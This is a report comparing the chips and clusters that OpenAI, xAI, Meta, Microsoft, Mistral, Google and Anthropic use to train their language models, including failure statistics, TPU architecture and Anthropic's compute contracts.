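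The division of hardware between training and inference need not be permanent. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) describes how OpenAI serves Astra's fastest mode from Blackwell GPUs, and presents the freedom to move GPUs between training, reinforcement learning and inference as a reason to buy them. A chip like Jalapeño gives up some of that freedom in exchange for cheaper inference. OpenAI needs enough inference to make this a reasonable trade.

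### xAI

xAI, the developer of Grok, trains its models at Colossus, a complex of data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Before SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, it was the only major independent AI developer to own most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. Its hardware is therefore a better guide to its training than OpenAI's would be. Even so, outside investors may share ownership of some of its data centres.

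xAI built its first site in a disused appliance factory in 2024. By its own account, it had 100,000 H100s running after 122 days and doubled the number of GPUs in another 92. In July 2025, its founder, Elon Musk, put the total at 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s. He said they were all for training Grok and that cloud providers handled inference. xAI had earlier described the other 200,000 as 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

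Such a mixture is hard to compare with a cluster of one chip type. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit formats by the H100's. On that measure, a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Colossus had about 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025. The 100,000 GPUs used to pretrain Astra equal about 253,000. OpenAI's pretraining run used roughly as much hardware as xAI's entire site had a year earlier, with less than half as many GPUs.

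xAI's announcement of Grok 4, also from July 2025, connects the site to a model. xAI wrote that it had used Colossus, its "200,000 GPU cluster", for reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. This is good evidence that Grok 4 learned on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. It is weaker evidence for the number, because a company can use a 200,000-GPU cluster without giving all of it to one job. Reinforcement learning also needs less communication between distant GPUs than pretraining does, since groups of them can generate rollouts separately. So even if all 200,000 GPUs did take part, the feat would not be the same as pretraining on 200,000.

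The second site, Colossus 2, uses Blackwell GPUs. Musk said in July 2025 that its first batch would be 550,000 GB200s and GB300s. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, so a count of "GB200s" can mean either that many GPUs or twice as many.

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first training cluster to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI disagreed, estimating from satellite images that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. xAI's claim that its two sites ended 2025 with more than a million H100-equivalents is also hard to reconcile with that estimate. If the first site had not grown since July, the second would have needed nearly 290,000 Blackwell GPUs to make up the difference, and in NVL72 racks these would draw about 480 megawatts. xAI may have counted GPUs that it had received but not yet switched on, or used a more generous conversion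 to H100-equivalents.

All the hardware in these statements is Nvidia's. Musk's numbers for Colossus 2 describe the site rather than a training run, so it is only a guess, though a natural one, that later Grok models were trained on the GPUs there. The first site, Colossus, is also an uncertain guide to what Grok models are trained on, because Anthropic now rents capacity there.

### Meta's Llama runs

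Meta's older models are much better documented than its newest, which is the reverse of OpenAI's record. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the hardware behind Llama 3.1 405B in detail, including how often it failed. Over 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,384 H100s, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance such as software updates, and the other 419 were unexpected.

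Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and failures in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72, together more than half of the total. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, unscheduled server maintenance 32, and the servers' CPUs only two. Six were cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong answer without reporting an error. These cases are particularly troublesome because the wrong numbers can spread through the gradients before anyone notices.

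The individual GPUs were fairly reliable, even though training stopped unexpectedly every three hours. The 419 interruptions occurred over about 21 million GPU-hours, or one for every 5.8 years of a single GPU's running time. But one failure stops the whole job, because all the GPUs must finish their part of a training step before the next can begin. Engineers then have to find and replace the faulty part, and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimiser.

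Meta handled most failures automatically and needed significant manual intervention only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. If that held for all of pretraining, failures could account for up to 11 percentage points of the roughly 15% gap between Meta's reported GPU-hours and the theoretical estimate. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour. Blackwell systems may be more or less reliable than Meta's H100s, but to pretrain Astra, OpenAI must have had some way of coping with very frequent failures.

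Running so many chips in sync also strains the power supply. When all the GPUs pause together, for example to wait for a checkpoint, the data centre's power use can instantly drop by tens of megawatts and then jump back up. Meta's engineers described this as a growing challenge for larger models.

Meta disclosed less about Llama 4, which followed in April 2025. The model card for Scout and Maverick, the two released versions, lists 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours. Meta also wrote that it was pretraining Behemoth, a much larger version that it never released, in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion FLOP/s each. If those were also H100s, utilisation was about 20%, close to the 19% that Nvidia later measured for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s in FP8.

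### Muse, MTIA and rented TPUs

Meta's current models belong to the Muse family, which began with Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta wrote that its new methods could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. This compares the amount of computation, not the hardware.

Meta most probably trains Muse on Nvidia GPUs, though this is only an inference from what it owns and has ordered. Nvidia announced in February 2026 that Meta would deploy millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI presumes that AI divisions inside large companies mostly use their parents' hardware, and most of Meta's hardware is Nvidia's. But Meta also needs many of its GPUs for advertising and content recommendations, which increasingly depend on large transformers too.

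Meta's in-house chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), also began with recommendations. Early versions only ran inference, for the models that decide which posts and advertisements people see. These models look up small pieces of data in enormous tables, so they need a different balance of memory and arithmetic from a language model. According to Meta's March 2026 roadmap, the MTIA 300 trains recommendation models, while the later MTIA 400, 450 and 500 are mainly for generative AI inference. MTIA's known training work is therefore on recommendation models, not on Muse.

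TPUs are a stronger candidate for a second training platform at Meta. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in February 2026 that Meta had signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to rent TPUs from Google to develop new models. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not link the TPUs to any Muse model. Epoch AI also lists a cloud deal between Meta and Google, but Google's cloud rents out Nvidia GPUs too, so the deal alone does not show that Meta uses TPUs. Meta also has a large contract with AMD.

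### Microsoft

Microsoft is one of the largest owners of AI chips, but much of its hardware serves OpenAI and other cloud customers. Its own models come from its Microsoft AI division and carry the prefix MAI. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's internal lab appears much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, and presumably uses much less compute.

The best-documented of these models is MAI-1-preview, a mixture-of-experts language model that Microsoft released for testing in August 2025. Microsoft said that it pretrained and post-trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, which is a good disclosure by current standards because it gives both the chip and the number. Astra's pretraining run used about 17 times as many H100-equivalents. Microsoft added that its GB200 cluster was already running, so its later models may well have moved to Blackwell.

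Microsoft's in-house accelerator is Maia. The company introduced the current version, Maia 200, in January 2026 as an inference chip. Microsoft optimised it for FP8 and FP4, the short formats that work best for inference, while much of training still depends on longer ones. Its specifications still resemble those of a GPU that could train a frontier model. Its peak speed is more than 5,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and more than 10,000 trillion in FP4, about the same as a GB200's, and it has 216 gigabytes of memory. The first uses Microsoft listed included serving OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia GPUs.

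Maia 200 may still be used in training. Microsoft said that its superintelligence team planned to use the chip to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, presumably to produce rollouts. This is the clearest example among the four companies of a plan to use an in-house chip to develop language models, not only to serve them to users. Microsoft did not say which MAI models would be trained on the chip's output.

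### Mistral and the evidence compared

Mistral, the French developer, has disclosed more than most of its larger rivals. It said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, from scratch on 3,000 H200s. Eassa also lists Mistral among the companies training on Blackwell. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million to support a data centre near Paris with 13,800 GB300s. Mistral could train future models on those GPUs, but the report is not evidence that it trained any existing model on them.

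The table covers the main models of all five companies. Where a developer described a cluster rather than a particular training run, the number is an upper limit.

| Model | Date | Chip | Number | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100 | Up to 16,384 | Very strong: detailed technical report |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (unreleased) | April 2025 | Probably H100 | 32,000 | Strong for the number, from Meta; chip inferred from the model's siblings |
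| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Mostly H100 and H200 | Up to 200,000 | Good for the site, from xAI; weak for the size of the run |
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | H100 | About 15,000 | Strong: Microsoft's announcement |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | H200 | 3,000 | Strong: Mistral's announcement |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Hopper and GB200 | Not known | Moderate: Nvidia's statement, which combines training and deployment |
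| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Probably Nvidia GPUs | Not known | Weak: inferred from Meta's hardware |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | GB200 | Not known | Strong: OpenAI names the site and systems |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Grace Blackwell, probably GB200 | More than 100,000 | Strong for pretraining: number from OpenAI executives, chip from Nvidia's chief executive |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | Probably Nvidia GPUs | Not known | Weak: inferred from OpenAI's training fleet |

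## How does Google train Gemini on its own TPUs?

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it designs itself and installs in its own data centres. It has named the TPU generation used for Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5, but its model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives only the chip family. Google has published an unusual amount about how the chips work and what happens when they fail. The fullest recent account, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), covers the training chips from 2017 to 2025. All four authors work for Google, so their specifications are more trustworthy than their comparisons with rival designs.

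### How a systolic array multiplies

A TPU's grid of multipliers is called a systolic array. A small one might have four cells, with the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Two tokens arrive, the first with the activations 5 and 6 and the second with 7 and 8. The outputs for the first token should be 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34, and those for the second should be 31 and 46.

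Activations enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each step, while partial sums move one cell down. A token's second activation enters the bottom row one step after its first enters the top row, so that it meets the partial sum coming down.

| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
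| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | third token | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | fourth token | third token | third token | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The finished outputs, in bold, leave through the bottom row. From step 3 onwards, a steady stream of tokens keeps all four cells busy. The chip reads each activation from memory once but uses it in two multiplications. Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, has BF16 arrays of 256 by 256 cells, so each activation is used in 256 multiplications and each array performs 65,536 of them per step. A 64-by-64 weight matrix, however, would occupy only one-sixteenth of such an array.

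The BF16 format also comes from these chips. Google introduced it with TPU v2 in 2017 because it had found that range matters more than precision for the numbers in neural networks. BF16 uses eight bits for the exponent, which sets a number's scale, and seven for the fraction, while the standard 16-bit format uses five and ten.

### Planning the computation in advance

Every training TPU since v2 has had two large cores, which contain the systolic arrays and a vector unit for other operations. A compiler called XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra) plans most of the data movement and the order of operations before training starts. A GPU handles these while the program is running, using caches that automatically keep recently used data near the processors and schedulers that choose which work to run next.

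Google's developers usually write models in JAX, a Python library. The XLA compiler receives the whole training step as a graph of operations, along with the size of every array. It merges operations where it can, so that the result of a multiplication can go straight into the next calculation without being written to HBM. It also works out when to copy data from HBM into the chip's small working memory, so that the next weights arrive while the chip is still using the current ones. The output is a series of very long instructions, each of which controls several parts of the chip at once. These instructions were 322 bits long on TPU v2 and are more than 50% longer on Ironwood.

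This arrangement saves silicon and makes timing predictable. Jouppi and colleagues also argue that two large processors are easier to program than many tiny ones, which is a fair point about the large, regular multiplications that make up most of pretraining.

TPUs are less well suited to work that their compiler, XLA, cannot predict in advance. XLA generally needs fixed array sizes, so developers must pad inputs of varying length or recompile the program. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to predict because where each token goes depends on the data. For irregular memory access, TPUs have small separate processors called SparseCores, which take up only about 5% of the chip's area. Google first built them for recommendation models and now also uses them to help with communication between chips. A researcher who invents an operation that XLA handles badly may have to write it by hand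 in Pallas, Google's lower-level language for TPUs.

A more basic problem for most developers outside Google is that they wrote their code in PyTorch and tuned it for Nvidia GPUs. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), Google began previewing native PyTorch support for TPUs only in April 2026. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes the new software, TorchTPU, as the replacement for an earlier workaround.

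One test suggests that moving a model's training between GPUs and TPUs need not harm the model. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) used TPUs to repeat the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on GPUs. Their version matched the original on data that neither had seen in training. Utilisation reached 57.4%, well above the 41% Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. But Olmo 3 7B has less than a fiftieth as many parameters and is much easier to split across chips, so the difference is weak evidence of which chip is better.

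### The torus and its optical switches

Google joins thousands of TPUs into a pod. Each chip has direct links to six neighbours, two in each of three dimensions, and the links at the edges loop round to the opposite side, forming a 3D torus. In a row of 16 chips, the loop cuts the longest route between two chips from 15 steps to eight. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest route in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps.

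A torus suits the all-reduce that combines gradients, because rings of chips can pass partial sums from neighbour to neighbour. It is worse for mixture-of-experts models, because any chip may need to send tokens to any other. Each Ironwood chip can send 600 gigabytes per second over its six links. But the links that cross the middle of a full pod together carry 76,800 gigabytes per second in each direction, which is less than 17 gigabytes per second for each of the 4,608 chips on one side. If every chip sent data to the far half at once, each would get about one thirty-sixth of its full speed. Developers can avoid most of this traffic by keeping a model's experts within a compact block of chips and using data parallelism between blocks.

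Nvidia's NVL72 has a different tradeoff. Any two GPUs can communicate at full speed, but the group has only 72, compared with 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod.

Since TPU v4, Google has built its pods from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Each cube fits in one rack, where copper cables connect the chips. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing optical links, and these 96 links run to 48 optical circuit switches. Inside a switch, tiny mirrors reflect the light from one fibre into another without reading the data it carries. Tilting the mirrors changes which cubes are directly connected and takes milliseconds.

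When a chip fails, the switches can leave out its cube and connect a spare from anywhere in the pod. The chips then form a complete torus again, so the compiled program does not need a new plan. An Ironwood pod contains 144 cubes. Four 2,048-chip jobs use 128 of them in total, which leaves 16 spares.

An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, one for every four TPUs. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, a system that needed all of them at once would be available only about 10% of the time.

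### Keeping a run going

A spare cube helps only after the training software has dealt with the failure. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes how Google handled such failures while training on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre. Even two full pods would contain 17,920 chips, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour.

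On earlier runs, a failure could delay training for ten minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. For Gemini 2.5, the software dropped the failed slice (a group of chips within a pod) and continued with the others. The interruption lasted only tens of seconds, and training then ran at about 97% of normal throughput until the slice recovered. Data parallelism presumably makes this possible, because the remaining slices still hold complete copies of the model. With three failures an hour, shortening each delay from ten minutes to thirty seconds would reduce the time lost to delays from 50% to 2.5%.

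Silent data corruption needs a different method, since the faulty chip reports no error. The system monitored the training metrics and immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious. The calculation is deterministic, so a different result on the repeat pointed to a hardware fault. Checksums, which are short summaries of each chip's intermediate results, then helped engineers find the chip at fault. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one in every 6,700 training steps. The system found and excluded chips with intermittent faults within a few minutes, a search that had previously taken hours.

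Ironwood adds hardware checks that can catch errors a chip makes identically each time it runs a calculation, which rerunning the calculation on that chip would miss. Its matrix units run built-in tests, and its vector units use idle moments to repeat a random sample of operations in a different part of the circuit. Jouppi and colleagues report that the vector-unit check has found defective chips that every other test missed.

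The chips spent 93.4% of the Gemini 2.5 run computing. About half of the remaining time went on reconfiguring around failures, and the other half on rare cases in which reconfiguration itself failed. Jouppi and colleagues cite the 93% as the run's "goodput", or share of productive time. However, the Gemini Team adds that about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model, so about 89% of the time went on new progress. Google's equivalent of the 93% figure was 97% for Gemini 1.0, which it trained at a smaller scale.

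These percentages measure time, not utilisation, which can be below 50% even on a chip that computes for 93% of a run.

### From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3

Google trained the first Gemini models, announced in December 2023, on a mix of TPU v4 and the cheaper v5e. The largest, Gemini Ultra, used "a large fleet" of TPU v4 chips, according to Google's technical report, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, which suggests that Google did not yet have enough v5e chips for Ultra. Google combined pods in several data centres, splitting the model within each pod and using data parallelism between pods, according to the report's infrastructure section, reproduced on HackerNoon. It also kept a few cubes of chips in each pod as spares.

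According to the Gemini Team, the model family that includes Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 was the first that Google trained on TPU v5p. The role of Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, is less clear. Google said in December 2024 that it had used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0, but Jouppi and colleagues leave Trillium out of their history of training chips because they consider it focused on inference. Google may have used it for particular models or for reinforcement learning rollouts, which would make all three statements true.

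By November 2025, Google was disclosing less. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that Google trained the model on TPUs using JAX, but the rest of its hardware paragraph could describe almost any TPU generation. The card is strong evidence that Google used TPUs, but it doesn't specify whether they were Ironwood, an older chip or several generations together.

### Ironwood, the eighth generation and Gemini 4

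Ironwood is the first TPU with a peak speed close to that of Nvidia's current GPUs. It reaches 2,307 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, against 2,500 trillion for a GB200, and has slightly more memory. Google announced two successors in April 2026. TPU 8t is mainly for pretraining, and TPU 8i is for inference and reinforcement learning, although both can run either kind of work.

| | TPU v5p | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
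|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Highest listed speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 459 in BF16 | 4,614 in FP8 | 12,600 in FP4 | 10,100 in FP4 |
| HBM | 96 GiB | 192 GiB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.8 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Chips per pod | 8,960 | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| Network | 3D torus | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |

Google's main claim about TPU 8t, like the table, compares speeds in different number formats. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a pod delivers nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation, Ironwood. He gives the new pod's speed as 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which matches 9,600 chips running in FP4, while an Ironwood pod reaches 42.5 × 10¹⁸ in FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi say that FP4 doubles the speed of TPU 8t's matrix units, so in FP8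 the new pod would be only about 1.4 times as fast as the old one. TPU 8t also has slightly less memory bandwidth per chip than Ironwood, but its links to neighbouring chips are twice as fast, which could matter as much as arithmetic speed for a large training run.

TPU 8i replaces the torus with a network called Boardfly, which connects all the chips within each small group directly and links each group to all the others. In a system of 1,024 chips, this cuts the longest route from 16 hops to seven. Shorter routes suit mixture-of-experts models, and also rollouts, because the chips exchange data for every new token.

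Google also plans to connect far more chips. A new data-centre network can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods, and Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can now spread one training job over more than a million TPUs. Vahdat sets a goodput target of over 97%. These are design limits and goals, whereas the 93.4% goodput for Gemini 2.5 comes from an actual run.

No public evidence firmly links a released model to Google's eighth-generation TPUs. Neither Google's April announcements nor its product page names a model trained on these chips. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both eighth-generation chips as "coming soon", while Ironwood was generally available. Google could still have used the new chips internally before offering them to customers, since it probably had v5e chips before its customers did.

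Google almost certainly pretrained Gemini 4 on TPUs, because it has said that it trains its models on the newest generations. Pretraining was under way by July 2026, when Google called it its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Judging by timing, Google probably used Ironwood for most of the run, because it had been deploying Ironwood for longer than TPU 8t, but it may have used some TPU 8t as well. A statement about hardware in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists with a date of 13 October 2026, would be much better evidence.

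| Model | Released | TPU generation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | February 2024 | v4 | Strong: technical report |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | v5p | Strong: technical report |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not known | Strong for TPUs in general: model card |
| Gemini 4 | Autumn 2026 | Probably Ironwood | Weak: inferred from timing and Google's general statements |

### Training by other developers

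Apple has given the most detailed account of training language models on TPUs outside Google. According to its 2024 paper on the models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, Apple trained the larger model, which runs on servers, on 8,192 TPU v4 chips. It divided them into eight slices of 1,024 and used only data parallelism between slices, much as Google did with its pods for Gemini 1.0. Utilisation was about 52%. Apple trained the smaller model, which runs on phones and other devices, on 2,048 TPU v5p chips. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini, so those models will also depend on Google's TPU training.

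Anthropic trains some of its Claude models on TPUs, and Meta has reportedly agreed to rent TPUs. The software company Lightricks used them to train video models with 13 billion parameters.

Google began by renting out TPUs in its own data centres and now also lets customers install them in theirs. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) put the number of TPU customers at nearly 100 in November. They include trading firms, retailers and universities as well as frontier developers, so most are probably not training large language models. Google first included sales of TPUs to other companies in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

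Price is a large part of the appeal. In the first independent inference tests of Ironwood, SemiAnalysis found up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The tests did not cover training. When Google sells or rents TPUs to competitors, it has fewer available for Gemini.

### Google's computing power

Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs. Epoch AI compared Google with the next three largest owners, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, by converting each company's chips into H100-equivalents. On this measure, an Ironwood TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s and a full pod as about 21,500. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra would equal roughly 12 Ironwood pods in computing power.

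The ranking's order is probably right, because the chips it leaves out, such as those that Meta and Microsoft design, are far less numerous than TPUs. The conversion is rougher because it ignores differences in memory and software, although Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

Google also has less computing power available to train Gemini than its lead in ownership suggests. Epoch AI's total includes TPUs that Anthropic and other cloud customers rent, and Google needs many of the rest to run Search, YouTube and Gemini for users.

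## What do Anthropic and Amazon train on?

Anthropic trains its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Its public statements describe Claude as a whole, so they don't show which chips the company used to train a particular model, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon also develops language models, and it trained at least one generation of them on a mix of Trainium and Nvidia chips.

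### Anthropic's statements

Anthropic (2026) said in an April announcement that it uses a mix of chips to match each job to the chip that suits it best and to make its service more resilient than it would be on one platform. According to Forlini, Anthropic also said in its securities filing that the mix keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

Anthropic also calls Amazon its primary training partner, which could mean primary by money spent, by chip-hours or by the importance of the runs, and "training" could include reinforcement learning rollouts. Anthropic used the phrase in October 2025 and again in April 2026, both times while announcing a large purchase of TPUs from Google. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the wording may have been partly diplomatic.

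The most specific statement about Trainium came later in April 2026, when Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". The statement does not give separate figures for training and serving.

### Supply contracts

Anthropic has signed large contracts for all three chip families. The table gives the main ones that specify a chip.

| Supplier | Chips | Agreed | Capacity | Delivery |
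|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | October 2025 | Up to 1 million chips, well over 1 gigawatt | 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | Next-generation TPUs | April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts | 2027 to 2031 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs at Colossus and Colossus 2 | May to October 2026 | Not known | Through 2029 |

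The Amazon agreement commits Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion over ten years, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) also reports. Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time, with an option to add up to $20 billion. Anthropic may also buy Trainium chips from generations after the fourth.

Anthropic's announcement of its second TPU deal gives the size only as "multiple gigawatts". The investment site inter.capital gives 3.5 gigawatts, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 gigawatts. The larger number may include capacity that Google supplies without Broadcom, but neither source explains the difference.

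Anthropic will get some of these TPUs outside Google's cloud. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic is also leasing data centres under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power. Forlini reports that the rent is $125.2 billion over five years.

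The SpaceX contracts give Anthropic access to Nvidia GPUs at the sites that xAI built to train Grok. They began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, or up to $45 billion by May 2029, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Anthropic announced the first contract alongside higher usage limits for Claude, which suggests it wanted the GPUs at least partly for serving customers. The published terms don't reserve the GPUs for inference, though, and xAI had already shown that they could train a frontier model.

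Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs from other clouds as well, including Microsoft's, and has a contract for AMD GPUs.

The suppliers' filings partly support this account. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. Of 18 relationships, only four are named in both Anthropic's prospectus and the other company's filings: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. The first three include one supplier for each chip family. Google's parent, Alphabet, refers in its filings only to "a private company".

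### Contracted and working capacity

Anthropic can't yet train on all the computing capacity it has contracted for. The Amazon and TPU contracts in the table add up to nearly 10 gigawatts. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts running, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The 1.4 gigawatts in that estimate is a weak starting point, because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Project Rainier's campus in Indiana had around 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the time, and a second Amazon site in Mississippi probably served Anthropic too. From these sites, Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 used about half of Anthropic's power.

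A Trainium2 chip counts as about 0.66 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates the company's total at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 842,000 to 1.72 million. OpenAI had about 1.74 million. The company's total doesn't depend much on the Trainium share. It would rise to 1.3 million if Trainium2 drew 20% of the power and fall to 1.11 million at 80%.

Epoch AI assumes that each Trainium2 chip uses about 871 watts, including its share of the power for the server and other computing equipment. At that rate, half of 1.4 gigawatts would run roughly 800,000 chips. The count could plausibly have grown to more than a million by April 2026, as Anthropic later stated, since Amazon was still adding Trainium2 capacity that spring.

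Anthropic's contracts will change the mix of chips it uses. One million Ironwood TPUs would provide about as much computing power as 2.3 million H100s, almost twice Anthropic's estimated total capacity at the end of 2025. If Google delivers them on schedule, TPUs could overtake Trainium as Anthropic's largest source of computing power, even though Amazon remains its "primary" partner. But one million is the maximum, and Anthropic may have received far fewer by December 2026.

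The financial commitments are firmer than the power figures. According to its amended filing, Anthropic has committed to pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as the suppliers deliver. A late data centre therefore delays both Anthropic's payments and its access to the chips.

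### Totals and spending in the filing

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story from September 2026, cites a confidential draft of the prospectus for a total of at least $518 billion over a decade. After the public filing on 26 October, Forlini counted between $542 billion and $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. Forlini lists the SpaceX deals and the Anthropic Direct leases separately. Adding them gives $788 billion to $813 billion, so Mowshowitz may have used the same figures and included both.

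The newest total for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion, from an amendment of 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of it falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and that Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030. The total includes both leases and purchases, and most of it is for computing and supporting infrastructure. It is much better evidence of what Anthropic may train on in 2030 than of what it used to train any model it has released.

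Current spending is much smaller but rising fast. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.3 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third quarter alone cost $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. That included $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which lowered Anthropic's profit margin.

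Downing reported that serving customers took less than a third of the first-half bill, or under $3 billion. Epoch AI believes that research and training also took most of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025. They took about half of OpenAI's.

### Trainium's design

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip division, designs Trainium. Like a TPU core, each Trainium core has a systolic array, or grid of multipliers. The grid is 128 by 128, and second- and third-generation chips have eight cores each. A 64-by-64 weight matrix would fill a quarter of this grid, but only a sixteenth of one of Ironwood's larger arrays. Smaller grids leave fewer multipliers idle when matrices are small, but require more frequent reads from memory when matrices are large.

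Each core has three other engines. The vector engine handles operations that combine many numbers, such as the sums needed to rescale a layer's outputs. The scalar engine applies the same function to each number separately. The third engine, a group of small programmable processors, runs any operations the others cannot. All four engines run at once from separate streams of instructions, so one can prepare data while another multiplies. As on a TPU, software controls what is kept in the core's working memory.

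Amazon's developer documentation gives the specifications below. The speeds are dense peaks in trillions of FLOP/s.

| | Trainium1 | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 2022 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| BF16 speed | 190 | 667 | 671 |
| FP8 speed | 190 | 1,299 | 2,517 |
| HBM | 32 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB |
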